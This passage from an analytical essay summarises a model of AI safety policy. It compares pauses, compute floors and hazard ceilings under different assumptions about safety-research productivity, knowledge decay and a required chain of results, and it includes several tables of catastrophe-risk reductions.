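Multiplying the safety share by five adds less than one unit of knowledge, while 51 extra months add more than four. Someone who thinks safety research is limited mainly by compute or AI labour should expect a smaller gap between the last two rows. Someone who thinks it is limited by slow thinking and long experiments might accept the table, but would then need to justify the square-root benefit from extra compute.

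### Better research later and knowledge that fades

The model's most important variations concern what happens to safety research as AI improves. Stronger AI could make research more productive, so in one variation Gan lets the yield triple over the scenario. In another, only half of the knowledge carries over from the bottom of the capability index to the top.

For each version, the table gives the minimum productivity at which a regulator can promise both the ceiling and the deadline, as a fraction of that version's fitted value.

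| Version | Necessary for any plan | Enough for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Yield triples | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |

If half of the knowledge loses its value, learn-then-replay fails even when safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Most of the learning in this plan happens before or early in development, which leaves the most time for that loss. Another plan might still work, since the necessary figure is lower.

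With a 36-month path, learn-then-replay becomes easier to guarantee, but it reduces five-year service value by 43 percent because customers now wait four years for any service.

Gan uses the same variations to compare start times for a 12-month pause that moves all capability compute to safety research. After the pause, development follows its usual path. In the main scenario, it is best to pause immediately, which reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A tripling yield doesn't change the best start time. If half of the knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible.

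Waiting clearly helps only when both happen. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Even in this case, choosing the wrong date would add only three percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the benefit of pausing at all.

Others see more value in late pauses. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in AI development, when the danger from going too fast is greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Bostrom (2026) finds that, under many assumptions, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment is best for people alive today. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

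Gan's results don't refute these views, because a tripled yield is a small increase for AI that can do a large share of safety research itself. But the results show that better research later is not enough to justify delaying a pause, since a late pause doesn't protect against the hazard that came before it.

A ceiling on the hazard can also determine when a pause must begin. With a tripling yield, fading knowledge and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard under the ceiling. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

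Gan also tests how much different rules reduce the risk when each uses a year of delay. The compute floors in the next table reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research. The pause moves capability compute to safety for up to a year, and the ceiling makes the company slow down whenever the hazard would otherwise exceed a set level. Each figure is how many percentage points the rule takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

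| Version | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| A quarter of the yield | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 |
| Safety learning grows with amount of compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 |

Floors and early pauses help in every version. The ceiling often does harm because it slows development only when the AI is already dangerous, so the company spends its extra months at high state hazard. The ceiling does best when late research is very productive. These results for the ceiling apply to one way of complying with it. A company that uses learn-then-replay complies much more safely because it does its research in advance.

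### A required chain of safety results

In all these versions, each month of research adds to S, whatever order the results come in. Suppose instead, as an illustration, that full protection requires a chain of results that takes at least 25 months from the start of the scenario, however much compute the company uses.

The critical-path bound then raises the minimum time from 17.2 months to 25 months, which is still within the 30 months allowed. But the company has to stay under the ceiling at every level of capability, not just the last, and it may need the results before the 30 months are over.

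The outcome depends on how much protection ordinary research can provide before the chain is finished. The table, calculated from Gan's hazards, gives the latest month in which the chain could finish without breaking either promise. The last column is an upper limit, and there may be no plan that reaches it.

| Protection available before the chain is complete | Latest finish under learn-then-replay | Latest finish under any plan |
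|---|---|---|
| None | Month 22 | Month 24 |
| Hazard halved | Month 24 | Month 26 |
| Hazard cut to an eighth | Month 27 | Month 28 |

With no early protection, a company at full speed reaches a capability of 0.29 in month 12, and at that level the AI's state hazard alone reaches the ceiling. The deadline requires the company to pass this level by month 24, but the chain isn't complete until month 25, so no plan can both meet the deadline and stay within the ceiling. Making safety research ten times as productive would not help unless it also shortened the chain.

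If ordinary research can halve the hazard, learn-then-replay fails by a month, but a different plan might succeed. If ordinary research can cut the hazard to an eighth, learn-then-replay succeeds with two months to spare. The same chain can therefore be fatal or harmless, depending on whether companies need its results for moderately capable AI or only for the most capable AI.

(These dates keep Gan's hazards, which assume that knowledge builds up smoothly. If the 75 percent judgment already allowed for an unfinished chain, the underlying hazards would be lower and the dates later.)

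Even in the most favourable row, the plan with a 7.5-month learning phase fails, because the company would need more than eightfold protection in month 23, two months before the chain was complete. It would have to spend about ten months learning before it resumed full-speed development.

A chain also changes how the length of a pause affects risk. In Gan's model, every month of an early pause adds some protection. In the eightfold case with a chain, a ten-month pause is long enough to keep the hazard under the ceiling, but a nine-month pause is not. The start date also matters less. A pause that starts in month 10 gives the chain as much extra time as one that starts immediately, as long as the company doesn't need the results before then.

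With no early protection, the company would have to pause for about 15 months before following the full-speed path, longer than the year that an American lead is supposed to allow. An international agreement might provide that much time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two rival countries. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In the main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than it is worth. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months.
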